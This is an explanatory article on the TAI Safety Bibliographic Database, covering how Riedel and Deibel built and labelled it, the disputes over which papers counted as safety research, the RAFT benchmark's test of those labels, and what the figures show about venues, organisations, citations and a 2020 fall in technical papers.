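# The TAI Safety Bibliographic Database and what it shows about where AI safety research is published

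## What is the database, and how was it built?

The TAI Safety Bibliographic Database is a catalogue of research on making transformative AI (TAI) safe, meaning AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released the first public version on 22 December 2020 and announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about the most effective ways of doing good, and on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Each entry gives the usual bibliographic details, the type of publication, the organisations connected with the work and, in most cases where this makes sense, a citation count.

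Riedel and Deibel (2020) built the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database to help potential donors judge organisations working on TAI safety, by collecting and analysing what each had written. They also wanted a base for later projects, such as a living review (a regularly updated survey of the field). In practice they put the donors' needs first, collecting research organisation by organisation and covering people outside those organisations much less well.

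Riedel is a physicist who studies how the everyday world emerges from quantum mechanics. He joined the Physics & Informatics Lab at the company NTT Research in October 2019, according to the company's *Jess Riedel on Decoherence, Research and Academia*. In the discussion under the post, Riedel called the database "a personal side project, not my day job" and said that neither he nor Deibel had technical expertise in AI safety. This helps explain why they relied on organisations and existing surveys to find papers, and why they did not try to grade the papers' quality.

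### Types of publication

AI safety researchers publish in several kinds of places, which differ mainly in who checks the work before readers see it. In peer review, an editor sends a paper to other experts, usually anonymous, who criticise it and advise on whether to publish. Academic journals use peer review, as do the big machine-learning conferences, which review submissions in a batch after a deadline and publish the accepted papers as proceedings.

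A preprint is a paper that its authors put on a public server such as arXiv or SSRN without waiting for peer review. Many preprints later appear in a journal or at a conference, but some never do. A white paper is a report that an institution, often a think tank or a university centre, publishes and endorses. Research forums are websites where people post arguments and results and readers respond in the comments. One of these, the AI Alignment Forum, specialises in AI safety.

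Each publishing route has drawbacks. The team starting the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal, argued in 2026 that traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the literature on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In their view, machine-learning conferences put too much weight on short-term capabilities. Preprints and forum posts reach readers quickly, but only the most popular ones reliably get deep expert scrutiny. The team has an interest in this argument because it supports the need for their journal, and Riedel is now one of the journal's two managing editors.

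The database sorts items into ten types.

| Type | What it covers | Review before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | Article in an academic journal | Peer review |
| Conference paper | Paper in the proceedings of an academic conference | Peer review |
| Manuscript | Paper on a preprint server, or meant for academic publication | No peer review |
| White paper | Report with the endorsement of an academic or policy institution | No external peer review |
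| Thesis | Academic dissertation | Acceptance by a university graduate programme |
| Book | Book from a publishing house | Editorial review |
| Book section | Part of a book | No separate rule |
| Magazine article | Article in a magazine | Editorial review |
| Newspaper article | Article in a newspaper | Editorial review |
| Web content | Blog and forum posts, wikis, press releases and other online material not meant for review | None |

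Most of the analysis uses a simpler split between web content and what the authors called traditionally formatted research: journal articles, conference papers, books, theses, white papers and manuscripts. The split is based on format, not peer review, so a preprint that no expert has examined counts as traditional, and a forum post counts as web content even if a dozen researchers have critiqued it in detail in the comments.

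White papers fit this scheme poorly. Riedel and Deibel described traditional research as intended for formal review, but they defined white papers as not externally peer-reviewed. In a chart caption, they also called manuscripts the only type that had not yet undergone peer or editorial review, which is correct only if an institution's endorsement counts as editorial review. Anyone who wants to know how much of the work is peer-reviewed has to look at journal articles and conference papers separately from the other types.

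### The four divisions and the core set

Besides its type, every item has a place in four two-way divisions:

- Traditional or web: whether the item is traditionally formatted research or web content.
- Safety organisation or other: whether it has a tie to at least one of 17 organisations with an explicit focus, at least in part, on TAI safety.
- Technical or meta: technical safety is about the design and understanding of TAI systems, and includes alignment, robustness and decision theory. Meta safety is about forecasting, governance, policy and deployment strategy.
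- Recent or older: dated 2016 or later, or 2015 and before.

Four two-way divisions sort the items into sixteen categories. Riedel and Deibel aimed for near-complete coverage of only two of these, technical research and meta research that is recent, traditionally formatted and from safety organisations. These two categories hold about 360 items, the core set used for most of the published analysis.

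Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is in the database but is too old for the core set. A 2019 forum post is excluded from the core set, however influential it was. A 2018 preprint on alignment by university researchers with no tie to any of the 17 organisations is also excluded, but it would be included if its authors had thanked one of those organisations for funding. The database's authors dated manuscripts from their first appearance and published articles from their publication, so a 2015 preprint that a journal printed in 2017 counts as recent.

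The database has about 570 further items, but its coverage is thin for the years before 2016 and for researchers outside the safety organisations. Organisations often lacked complete records of their own output from before 2016, and filling the gaps took too much work. Nobody could supply a list of work by outside researchers, so the only way to find it was to search review articles and the wider literature. Riedel and Deibel thought such a noisy process would bias their figures.

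Web content was the hardest to cover because documenting every blog post on TAI safety was not feasible. The authors included only posts that seemed notable in the community, a standard they admitted was subjective. In a comment on LessWrong, Riedel counted 358 web items, including 106 from the AI Alignment Forum, 38 from LessWrong and 17 from the Effective Altruism Forum, and called the procedure for including them "pretty random". The numbers therefore reflect which posts the authors happened to come across, and comparing them with the 360 papers in the core set would not show the field's real balance between forums and formal publication. For this reason, the authors left web content out of nearly all their quantitative analysis.

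### The 17 safety organisations

The list contains university centres, company laboratories, small non-profits and bodies that mainly support other people's research. The descriptions below are of the organisations as they were in 2020.

| Organisation | What it was |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Bay Area project on AI forecasting and strategy |
| AI Safety Camp | Volunteer-run programme where newcomers try out research |
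| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | Non-profit supporting university research groups |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) | Cambridge University centre on AI and society |
| Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) | Technical research centre at the University of California, Berkeley |
| Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) | London institute with a focus on preventing suffering, formerly the Foundational Research Institute |
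| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | Cambridge University centre on threats to humanity's survival |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Think tank at Georgetown University, Washington |
| DeepMind | Google's AI laboratory in London |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | Oxford University institute under Nick Bostrom |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Boston non-profit for outreach and grants |
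| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) | Independent institute on catastrophic risks |
| Global Priorities Institute (GPI) | Oxford University institute for philosophy and economics |
| Median Group | Small Berkeley group studying AI timelines and other risks |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Berkeley non-profit for mathematical work on alignment |
| OpenAI | San Francisco AI laboratory |
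| Ought | San Francisco non-profit working on ways to oversee AI reasoning |

Riedel and Deibel linked a paper to an organisation if an author listed the organisation as an affiliation or the paper explicitly acknowledged it as a funder. In a few cases they relied on what the organisation told them instead. They added a link when an organisation said it had very probably supported the author while the paper was in preparation, and removed one when an organisation said its support had been very minimal.

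Many papers had ties to more than one organisation. The pair used fractional credit for their totals, dividing each paper and its citations equally among its organisations. If a paper had 30 citations and three organisations, each organisation received a third of a paper and ten citations. The pair knew that the real contributions were seldom equal, but they had no feasible way of finding out who had done what.

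These rules work well for a conventional research institute but badly for some of the other organisations. BERI does not require the researchers it helps to mention it, so acknowledgements capture only part of its work. AI Impacts put much of its research on a blog and a continually revised wiki, neither meant for formal publication, and the database includes only its featured articles. MIRI had stopped publishing its research by default, and its only 2020 entries besides blog posts were papers that had been available as preprints for several years. AI Safety Camp is overcounted instead, since its total includes papers from a 2019 spin-off programme for more experienced researchers. A donor who compared these four with, say, CHAI on paper counts alone would be comparing different kinds of activity, and the post includes a warning to that effect.

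### Finding the papers

Riedel and Deibel found papers in two main ways, one of which was through the organisations. Most organisations kept a public list of publications or researchers, but the lists were usually out of date and hard to process automatically. So Riedel and Deibel also emailed the organisations to ask for help with missing papers. Almost all replied. Riedel had the impression that small organisations answered more readily than large ones, which would tilt the coverage slightly towards the small ones.

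The other way was to search surveys and reading lists that other people had compiled. These included the reviews of AI safety organisations' output that Larks, a forum writer, had written every year since 2016 to advise donors. The authors also used the Alignment Newsletter by Rohin Shah, a researcher at CHAI, and its spreadsheet, which summarised many papers. They took further lists from Jérémy Perret, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, and CHAI, whose annotated bibliography dated from 2016.

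The review articles ran from Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) to Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). MIRI's technical research agenda, by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, and a 2018 literature review by Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter came in between.

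Both routes work better for older papers. A review article can cite only work that already exists, and an organisation may not yet know what its researchers have released in the past few months. The 2020 entries were therefore probably less complete than those for earlier years, and Riedel and Deibel expected to fill in some of the gaps later.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who wrote two of the reviews on the source list, suggested in the comments that papers could also be found by following citations and checking relevant authors' personal web pages. Riedel answered that they had tried both and found too few new papers per hour of work. Knowing which citations are worth following also takes expertise that he and Deibel lacked. He conceded that they had no easy way to track unaffiliated researchers and that this was unfair to those researchers.

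### Tags, citation counts and release

The authors kept everything in Zotero, a free program for storing and organising references. Riedel said that he could turn a standard identifier into a complete entry with one click, or a title into one with two or three. Corresponding with people about their papers and deciding how to classify each one took longer.

They recorded those decisions as tags. They tagged an item "TechSafety" or "MetaSafety" if it passed their test for safety research, which depended largely on whether concern about TAI had motivated the work. Papers they imported from a reading list and then rejected stayed in the library as "NotSafety", and borderline ones got "AmbiguousSafety" so that somebody could return to them. Other tags named the safety organisation or marked the item as coming from elsewhere. They said they had classified more than 1,500 papers, and the database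 proper has roughly 930 items, so several hundred must have been rejects or open cases. Because these stayed in the library, later users can inspect the rejections and reverse them.

The authors collected citation counts with a Zotero plugin by Anton Beloglazov and Max Kuehn, which looks up each item on Google Scholar and copies the count into its Zotero entry. When the plugin found nothing, they looked up the count by hand and labelled it as manual. They also overrode the result in a couple of cases where they noticed that the plugin had confused one paper with another. Google Scholar temporarily bans users who send too many queries, so the authors asked readers for help adapting the plugin to avoid this.

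The method gives only a running total of citations for each paper, so the database cannot be used to find how many a paper received in a given year. Forum posts do not collect citations on Google Scholar. Riedel suggested that comments and upvotes might identify the notable posts if a later version tried to cover forums properly.

The authors released the live Zotero library along with snapshots as a Google Sheet and in two file formats, and a compact version for people who only wanted to read the list. In May 2021 they added a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone use and modify the database, provided they cite the authors and release any derivative work on the same terms.

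## What counted as safety research, and how reliable were the labels?

Riedel and Deibel judged each work by five rules:

- Concern about good outcomes from TAI must directly motivate the work, and the work must have something of substance to contribute to them. It need not mention TAI.
- It must have real content on AI safety, and not only on making AI more capable.
- Its intended readers must be researchers. This rules out popular books and articles, and papers that only try to recruit researchers, but not a widely sold book with serious research in it, such as *Superintelligence*.
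- It must reach a low, subjective threshold of seriousness. Anything that arXiv accepts would pass.
- It need not have gone through peer review, so white papers, preprints and book chapters can all qualify.

The rule about motivation was the hardest to apply. Far more papers are relevant to the safety of TAI than two people could catalogue, so relevance alone could not be enough. Riedel and Deibel gave the case of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misread them. Most researchers who study these want more capable systems or fewer near-term accidents, even if their results might one day help with TAI. Riedel and Deibel therefore excluded a paper if somebody would probably have written it even without any concern about TAI.

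Accepting only papers that mention TAI would have avoided this guesswork, but Riedel and Deibel wanted to support researchers whose colleagues would find such talk strange, and to help those researchers find each other's work. Their rule therefore depended on what a paper's authors had in mind, which they admitted was a subjective judgment.

Web content had to pass a notability test, but preprints did not. The test let in some influential posts that a blanket exclusion would have lost, but an obscure preprint could enter the database while an equally good and obscure forum post could not. The inclusion rules therefore biased any count towards formal formats.

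Some works were hard to classify as technical or meta safety. Riedel and Deibel put review articles about technical research under technical safety. They classified philosophy by its use. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when a reliable predictor has already acted on a forecast of your choice, counted as technical safety because it bears on how to design a system that makes decisions, while philosophy about how society ought to deploy TAI counted as meta safety. They left out work purely on the moral worth of animals, although they accepted that an AI with bad goals regarding animals would be a danger. They also generally excluded papers on self-driving cars. When they could not tell whether a speculative paper was about safety, they leaned towards including it.

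### The labels in practice

Anyone can check some of these decisions, because *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) turned them into a test for language models. Riedel was a co-author, and the two lead authors worked at Ought, one of the 17 safety organisations. The test includes 50 randomly chosen items with their labels, 28 of them "TAI safety research" and 22 "not TAI safety research". Technical and meta safety share one label, so nobody can use these items to check how the two were separated.

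Many of the labels are easy to defend. Stuart Armstrong's *Utility Indifference* (2010), on making an AI indifferent to whether humans blow it up, counts as safety research. So does a 2020 paper by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp on whether to centralise AI governance. The 1973 economics article *Incentives in Teams* does not count, and neither does a paper on teaching a four-legged robot to move by imitating animals. A 2017 *New York Times* article about researchers who teach AI systems to behave is on the right subject but does not count because it was written for the general public.

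Other labels are puzzling. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, is labeled "TAI safety research", but it discusses the destruction of the Earth by such things as a microscopic black hole. Tegmark and Bostrom argued that the Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, since observers can exist only on planets that have survived. From the ages of planets, they calculated that such catastrophes strike at most about once in a billion years. Their abstract does not mention AI, and it is hard to see why anyone would need to be concerned about TAI to write the paper.

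A closely related 2020 paper by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Michael Bonsall uses the timing of evolution on Earth to argue that intelligent life is rare. Its label is "not TAI safety research". Sandberg and Drexler worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, as Bostrom did, so a preference for that institute's authors would not explain the difference.

Other labels in the 50 are similarly odd. A paper on a tournament for predicting people's choices in economic experiments, with Stuart Russell among its many authors, counts as safety research. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* does not, although its abstract lists runaway AI among the dangers. *Thread: Circuits*, a project to reverse-engineer a neural network, doesn't count either. A paper on learning what people want from their stated preferences counts, but one on how robots can learn this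 from people's corrections does not. This may be because only the first paper's abstract mentions safety and systems that exploit flaws in their rewards, even though the rules were meant to protect authors who didn't mention safety.

About five of the 50 labels look doubtful under the written rules, though another reader would draw up a different list. In his documentation for RAFT, Riedel said that he and Deibel had invented the criteria and "undoubtedly made mistakes" in applying them. He had volunteered his time and paid Deibel $20 an hour with his own money.

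### The dispute over AugMix

In the comments under Riedel and Deibel's post, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt pointed out a more damaging inconsistency. He compared two 2019 papers with the same first author, Dan Hendrycks. The database included AugMix, a method for training image classifiers to cope with distorted pictures, but not *Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, which tests how well classifiers cope with them. The missing paper had four times as many citations as AugMix and would have topped the 2019 list by a wide margin. Steinhardt thought the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind.

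Steinhardt thought the database was tilted towards large organisations and that this hurt junior PhD students most. He acknowledged his own bias, but named Hendrycks and Aditi Raghunathan as students who would rank at or near the top in most years if the database covered all their safety work. Riedel replied that the tilt was towards safety organisations of any size, and Steinhardt accepted the correction. Students' borderline papers still had to appear in a review article to be included.

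Riedel then volunteered that he considered Hendrycks's papers very borderline. He said he would probably not include such work if he were classifying it now, because he thought it would exist even if nobody worried about TAI. He added the missing papers for the time being but expected to drop them at the next review.

Steinhardt also questioned how the database treated verification, which means proving mathematically that a neural network's answer will stay the same when its input changes within set limits. The database included work on this by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Percy Liang, but not comparable papers by Eric Wong and Jeremy Cohen from Zico Kolter's group, and Steinhardt could see no reason for the difference. He added that the database included almost all of DeepMind's papers on adversarial robustness, although about half of them covered nearly the same topics as Wong's and Cohen's,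 and some were follow-ups to Wong's. He argued that if Wong's and Cohen's papers were excluded, those DeepMind papers should be too. Riedel agreed to drop most of them.

This eased Steinhardt's worry about younger researchers, since a strict rule would at least apply to everyone. It also meant the database contained a batch of DeepMind papers that one of its two makers no longer thought belonged there, which matters for any comparison of organisations by output.

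Steinhardt objected to the counterfactual test itself. He granted that papers like Hendrycks's would probably have come out within three years anyway, but it seemed unreasonable to him to require that a paper be harder to replace than that. He thought most of the included papers from CHAI and DeepMind would fail such a test. He also suspected that a rule about motivation pushes people to judge papers by an organisation's reputation, and Riedel agreed that it could.

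Riedel then explained that by "motivation" he meant whether a topic was unusually likely to lead to results on TAI safety, not whether the authors were altruistic. This test differs from the one in the written rules. Wong's work on verification could well pass Riedel's test even if someone would have done it without any thought of TAI.

Riedel set out four requirements that any set of rules had to meet:

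- They must not depend on a paper's quality or importance, which he and Deibel could not assess.
- They must let in papers that are explicitly about TAI safety.
- They must not let in every paper that is merely relevant to it.
- They must not shut out papers just because the authors fail to mention it.

He was willing to drop either the requirement about explicit papers or the one about silent authors, but without the other two the work would become unmanageable. Steinhardt replied that none of this settled the borderline cases and that a fifth requirement was needed, but he could not think of one that would be quick to apply.

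Steinhardt offered a thought experiment. Suppose a few MIRI researchers had written papers on verification and academics had ignored them. Those papers would probably have met the criteria for inclusion. In reality, early papers by Wong and Kolter and by Raghunathan and her co-authors had given other researchers a promising way forward, and a large literature had followed. Steinhardt thought this was plainly the better outcome, so it made no sense to include only the ignored papers. Riedel said he might well have included the hypothetical MIRI papers, partly because MIRI would have explained the link to TAI, and partly because, as a layman, he could have been fooled into seeing a stronger link than there was. But he concluded that the MIRI papers should be left out too.

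Steinhardt proposed including early work that had opened an important line of research for TAI, such as the first papers on adversarial examples. Riedel liked the idea and said that an ideal database would use such a rule, but he had no way to apply it. He could not tell from the abstracts of the verification papers that they were notable. Citation counts would not help, since he would need to know how often TAI safety papers in particular had cited them. He asked for expert collaborators.

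Steinhardt had the stronger argument about consistency. Riedel conceded the main examples, and his remedy of cutting whole groups of papers would have made the labels more consistent but excluded work that some safety researchers valued. But Steinhardt never produced a rule that two people without technical training could apply to 1,500 papers.

### Could other people reproduce the labels?

RAFT, a benchmark by Alex and colleagues, offers a different kind of check on the labels. It tests how well language models do 11 classification tasks, of the sort usually given to research assistants, after only 50 examples of each. One task is to decide from a paper's title, abstract and publication details whether it is TAI safety research. The instructions for this task repeat the database's criteria almost word for word, and its test set has 1,639 items.

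For a human comparison, the team hired crowdworkers through the company Surge and gave them the same instructions and examples. The workers first had to qualify on 20 practice items, and could look things up online. Five of them labelled each of 100 randomly chosen test items, and the team used the majority answer.

The scores use a measure called F1. For the label "TAI safety research", precision is the share of the papers a labeller marks as safety research that really have the label, and recall is the share of the papers with the label that the labeller finds. The formula is

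F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

so a high score needs both. Suppose 50 papers out of 100 have the label, and a labeller marks 40, of which 30 are right. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. The same calculation for the papers without the label gives 0.73. RAFT averages the two, for a final score of 0.70.

The crowdworkers scored 0.609. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, scored 0.656 with labelled examples in its prompt. Both results look better than they are when compared with the 0.344 scored by giving every paper the more common label. The two labels are split about 52% to 48%, so tossing a coin for each paper would score about 0.50. The crowdworkers labelled only 100 items, so chance could move their score by almost 0.1 in either direction, and the figures don't establish that GPT-3 was better.

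Alex and colleagues attribute the weak human result to a lack of expertise in AI safety research. This was the only one of the 11 tasks that they marked as combining long inputs, detailed instructions and a need for specialist knowledge. Their trials with GPT-3 suggest that the written rules were of limited use without that knowledge and that similar labelled examples helped much more, though the numbers are rough because there were only 50 labelled items. Replacing a generic instruction with task-specific ones raised GPT-3's score only from 0.462 to 0.480. Showing it the labelled papers most similar to the one in question, instead of random ones, raised the score from 0.480 to 0.696.

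The team expected that beating the crowdworkers across all 11 tasks would take substantial advances. The next year, *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) introduced T-Few, a method that trains a small set of added parameters on the 50 examples instead of putting them in a prompt. T-Few averaged 0.758 against the crowdworkers' 0.735, and its lead on the safety task was much larger. *Automated Few-shot Classification with Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (Aly, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced AuT-Few, which selects prompts automatically and did slightly better than T-Few on the safety task.

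| Labeller | Source | F1 on the safety task |
|---|---|---|
| More common label every time | Alex and colleagues | 0.344 |
| GPT-3 without examples | Alex and colleagues | 0.362 |
| Crowdworkers | Alex and colleagues | 0.609 |
| GPT-2 with examples | Alex and colleagues | 0.612 |
| GPT-3 with examples | Alex and colleagues | 0.656 |
| T-Few | Liu and colleagues | 0.736 |
| AuT-Few | Aly and colleagues | 0.742 |

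All these models are several generations old, so their scores don't show what AI can do in 2026. Researchers still use RAFT. *CAOS* (2026), for example, reports experiments on it with the older model Llama2-7B. Those experiments measure how many candidate labels a method must offer to be reasonably likely to include the right one, so the results can't be compared with the F1 scores.

The crowdworkers' low agreement with Riedel and Deibel does not show that the labels are wrong, because the crowdworkers had little to go on. They had to work out from a title and an abstract why somebody had written a paper, or whether a blog post had made an impression on a community they did not belong to.

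The later models' higher scores do not show that the labels are right, either. A model trained on 50 of the labels learns to reproduce the judgments of the people who assigned them, including their mistakes. It may also predict the labels from subject matter alone. In one run that Aly and colleagues published, their system replaced the two label names with "agent" and "learning", words unrelated to anyone's motives. Still, a score of 0.74 would be hard to reach if the labels were arbitrary.

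To check the labels properly, AI safety researchers would need to label a random sample independently, under the same rules. Alex and colleagues invited stronger human baselines of this kind. For two of the other datasets in RAFT, three contractors labelled each item and the majority label was used, but Riedel described no such procedure for the safety labels. Without independent labelling, the best evidence against the labels is the mismatched pairs among the 50 examples and the robustness papers that Riedel himself wanted to remove.

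## What do the figures show about venues, organisations and growth?

Riedel and Deibel's published charts cover only the core set and leave out web content. They show how the 17 organisations divided their formal output between journal articles, conference papers and other types, but not how much of their research went into forum posts instead.

### Forums and other web content

Riedel's count of web items gives these shares of the roughly 930 items in the database:

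| Type of item | Items | Share of about 930 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Forum posts | 106 | 11% |
| LessWrong posts | 38 | 4% |
| Effective Altruism Forum posts | 17 | 2% |
| Other web content | 197 | 21% |
| All web content | 358 | 38% |

The three forums together supplied 161 items, or 17%.

These shares are correct only if Riedel's count and the total of 930 cover the same items. They may not, because the Zotero library also holds rejects. One reject, a DeepMind blog post about a language model with a long memory, appears in *TAI safety research*, RAFT's public sample of 50 labelled items. If the 358 web items include rejects, they should be compared with the 1,500 or more items that the pair classified, which lowers the shares to at most 24% for web content and 11% for the three forums.

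Neither calculation gives the forums' share of the field, because the pair chose web content haphazardly. They might have doubled the number of forum posts in the database by reading the Alignment Forum for another month, even if what researchers were writing had stayed the same.

The split between the forums is also imprecise, because the same text often appears in several places. The sample lists Jacob Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* as a 2018 Alignment Forum post, but the essay was first published elsewhere. Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, so some of the 106 could as easily have been listed under LessWrong.

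A later database has a similar gap. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a database that grew from about 350 papers to close to 4,000 by following citations. The database's creator warned that this method misses many blog posts and other work that is not on arXiv, and that the choice of starting papers biases which others are included.

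### The share of peer-reviewed work

Riedel and Deibel did not calculate what share of the formal research was peer-reviewed, and their chart of publication types could mislead a reader who tried to work it out. In the caption, they describe manuscripts as the only unreviewed type, so a reader might count every other type as peer-reviewed, including white papers. A think tank that published only its own reports would then appear to have had all of its research peer-reviewed.

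Sometimes a white paper differs from a manuscript only in where its authors posted it. *Vingean Reflection* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, is about how a self-improving AI could reason reliably about its more intelligent successors. MIRI hosts it on its own website, and *TAI safety research* lists it as a report, Zotero's name for a white paper. If Fallenstein and Soares had posted it on arXiv instead, it would presumably count as a manuscript.

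Conference papers are also a mixed group because they include workshop papers, and workshops usually review papers less strictly than the main conferences do. The sample includes one by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, from the proceedings of a 2019 workshop on AI safety, on how to stop AI agents from disrupting their surroundings unnecessarily.

A sound calculation would start from the two peer-reviewed types:

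peer-reviewed share = (journal articles + conference papers) ÷ all research

The peer-reviewed share of an organisation's output depends on how much web content it produced. Suppose an organisation has 100 formal items, 60 of them peer-reviewed. Its share is 60% if it wrote nothing else, 40% if its staff also wrote 50 forum posts, and 12% if they wrote 400. Because adding web content can only lower the share, the share within formal work is an upper limit on the share within everything the organisation wrote, as long as the list of formal work is complete. The database can supply this upper limit but not the true figure.

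Many manuscripts from 2019 and 2020 were probably still awaiting publication in a journal or conference proceedings when Riedel and Deibel released the database in December 2020. A share calculated from that release would therefore understate how much of the work from those years was eventually peer-reviewed.

### How the organisations compare

Riedel and Deibel named CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI as the largest contributors to technical safety.

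Their fractional credit rule can reverse the order of two organisations. Suppose Institute A writes eight papers alone, and Institute B is linked to 15 papers, each also linked to two other safety organisations. B leads by 15 to 8 on a simple count, but A leads by 8 to 5 with fractional credit, because B gets a third of the credit for each of its papers. The advantage is that no paper counts twice, so the organisations' totals add up to the real number of papers.

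A less obvious weakness of fractional credit is that only the 17 safety organisations share it. If nine university researchers write a paper with one person at DeepMind, and no other safety organisation is linked to it, DeepMind gets credit for the whole paper. AugMix is this sort of case, with a PhD student as first author and co-authors at DeepMind. Funders also get the same share as the organisation whose staff did the work. If a CHAI paper thanked the Future of Life Institute for a grant, each would get half the credit.

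Three organisations did more than their totals suggest:

- **BERI** loses its share of a paper when researchers do not mention it, and the other safety organisations linked to the paper get that share. Undercounting BERI therefore inflates the totals of the groups that it helps.
- **AI Impacts** probably gets no credit in the charts even for its featured articles, since they are web pages.
- **MIRI** announced its policy of keeping most new research private in November 2018, so a low total says little about how much its staff did afterwards.

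*Cheating Death in Damascus*, a decision theory paper by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, is one of the old MIRI preprints that the database dates to 2020. It had been available since at least 2017, so a reader looking for signs of MIRI's current research would find work at least three years old.

### What the collaboration table measures

Riedel and Deibel also made a table of how much the organisations worked together, with a row and a column for each. Each cell shows the fraction of the row organisation's technical papers that are also linked to the column organisation, and the same fraction for its meta safety papers. Where an organisation's row meets its own column, the cell instead shows the fractions of its papers that have no link to any other safety organisation.

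Each row gives shares of that organisation's own papers, so two partners can have different figures for the same joint work. If a large laboratory has 40 technical papers, a small institute has five, and they share four, the laboratory's row would show 10% and the institute's row 80%. Someone reading only the institute's row would think the partnership was important to both. The figures in a row can also add up to more than 100%, because a paper linked to three organisations appears in two columns of each organisation's row.

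Two organisations can share a paper without their teams having worked together, because one author may have two affiliations or one organisation may have paid for work that the other did. The table also leaves out partners beyond the 17, so an organisation that worked constantly with outside university departments could look as if it always worked alone.

### Why citation totals mislead

The post lists the most-cited technical and meta papers for each year and charts each organisation's citations. Riedel and Deibel warned readers strongly about these figures because they thought citations measure, at best, how much people discuss a paper. They compared relying on citations to judging the importance of topics by how much people talk about them on Twitter.

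The lists depend heavily on which borderline papers are in the database. Work on self-driving cars, or on how to interpret neural networks, has many readers who are not concerned about TAI, so a few such papers can fill the top places. The Hendrycks paper that would have topped the 2019 list is one example. Riedel and Deibel advised readers to start at the top and skip any papers that didn't seem devoted enough to TAI safety. That is reasonable for finding things to read, but two people who did it would get different rankings.

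The chart covers only the 17 safety organisations, while the lists also include papers by people outside them. A paper could therefore come first in its year's list without adding to any organisation's total.

The age of papers also distorts the totals. A 2016 paper had four more years to collect citations than a 2020 paper, which puts a young organisation such as CSET, founded in 2019, at a disadvantage. The dating rule makes it hard to correct for this by comparing papers from the same year. *Cheating Death in Damascus* counts as a 2020 paper but had three extra years to collect citations, so it would look unusually successful beside a paper first released in 2020.

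Subject also affects citation counts. Machine-learning papers generally collect citations much faster than papers in philosophy or policy, because far more people write in machine learning and they publish more often. The gaps between organisations were so large that Riedel and Deibel had to add enlarged versions of the citation plots to make the smaller totals readable. A donor could easily mistake these gaps for differences in quality, when much of the variation may come from the choice of subject. More papers do not necessarily mean more progress, either. The maker of the later database described in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* thought that most of its nearly 4,000 papers lacked substance, and blamed academic careers that reward novel and citable work.

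### The fall in technical papers in 2020

Riedel and Deibel found that the safety organisations produced fewer technical papers in 2020 than in 2019. They had expected output to grow every year.

| Technical safety research | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from safety organisations | 73 | 50 | −23 (−32%) |
| Formal papers from everyone else | 19 | 32 | +13 (+68%) |
| All formal papers | 92 | 82 | −10 (−11%) |
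| Total including web content | 125 | 161 | +36 (+29%) |

The figures for everyone else are all formal papers minus the safety organisations' papers. The 161 in the last row is unrelated to the 161 forum posts in Riedel's comment, which cover all years and both kinds of safety research.

Chance could explain part of this. If papers appear independently and at the same average rate in both years, the difference between the two yearly counts typically varies by about the square root of their sum. For the safety organisations that is √123, or about 11, so a fall of 23 is about twice the usual variation. For all formal papers it is √174, or about 13, so a fall of 10 is within the usual variation. The calculation is rough, because papers from one project or conference tend to arrive together, which makes large swings more common. Still, only the fall within the safety organisations needs much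 explaining. Riedel and Deibel saw a fall at many of these organisations, including all four of the largest technical contributors, so a change of plan at one laboratory cannot be the whole cause.

Meta safety did not fall, and any explanation has to account for that.

The pandemic may explain some of the missing technical papers, most of which were conference papers, but the database contains nothing that could confirm this. The number of meta-safety conference papers went up. The three biggest machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, moved online and accepted more papers in 2020 than in 2019, and researchers had submitted their papers for that year's ICLR and ICML before most countries locked down in March. The pandemic may still have slowed work meant for later conferences, or disrupted technical teams more than people who write about policy.

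Riedel and Deibel thought that gaps in the 2020 entries from late reporting might have had a large effect. Such gaps should also have reduced the count of meta safety papers, and should have affected outside researchers most, because the pair had no organisation to ask about them. Yet the count of outside technical papers rose from 19 to 32. Late reporting could still explain part of the fall if the big technical laboratories were slower to report than the policy institutes, which fits Riedel's impression that large organisations answered his emails less readily. Searching again for 2020 papers from the same 17 organisations would test this by showing whether the total rises towards 73.

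The dating rules make the fall harder to explain, because they should inflate the count for the latest year. If a field released ten preprints every year, five would, for example, reach a journal the following year and five never would. At the end of 2020, the database would then list ten papers for 2019: the five preprints from that year that no journal published, and five from 2018 that came out in journals in 2019. For 2020 it would list 15: all ten new preprints and the five from 2019 that had just reached a journal. Output would seem to rise by half although it had not changed. The database's actual count fell despite this bias, so the underlying drop in the papers that Riedel and Deibel found may have been larger than 23.

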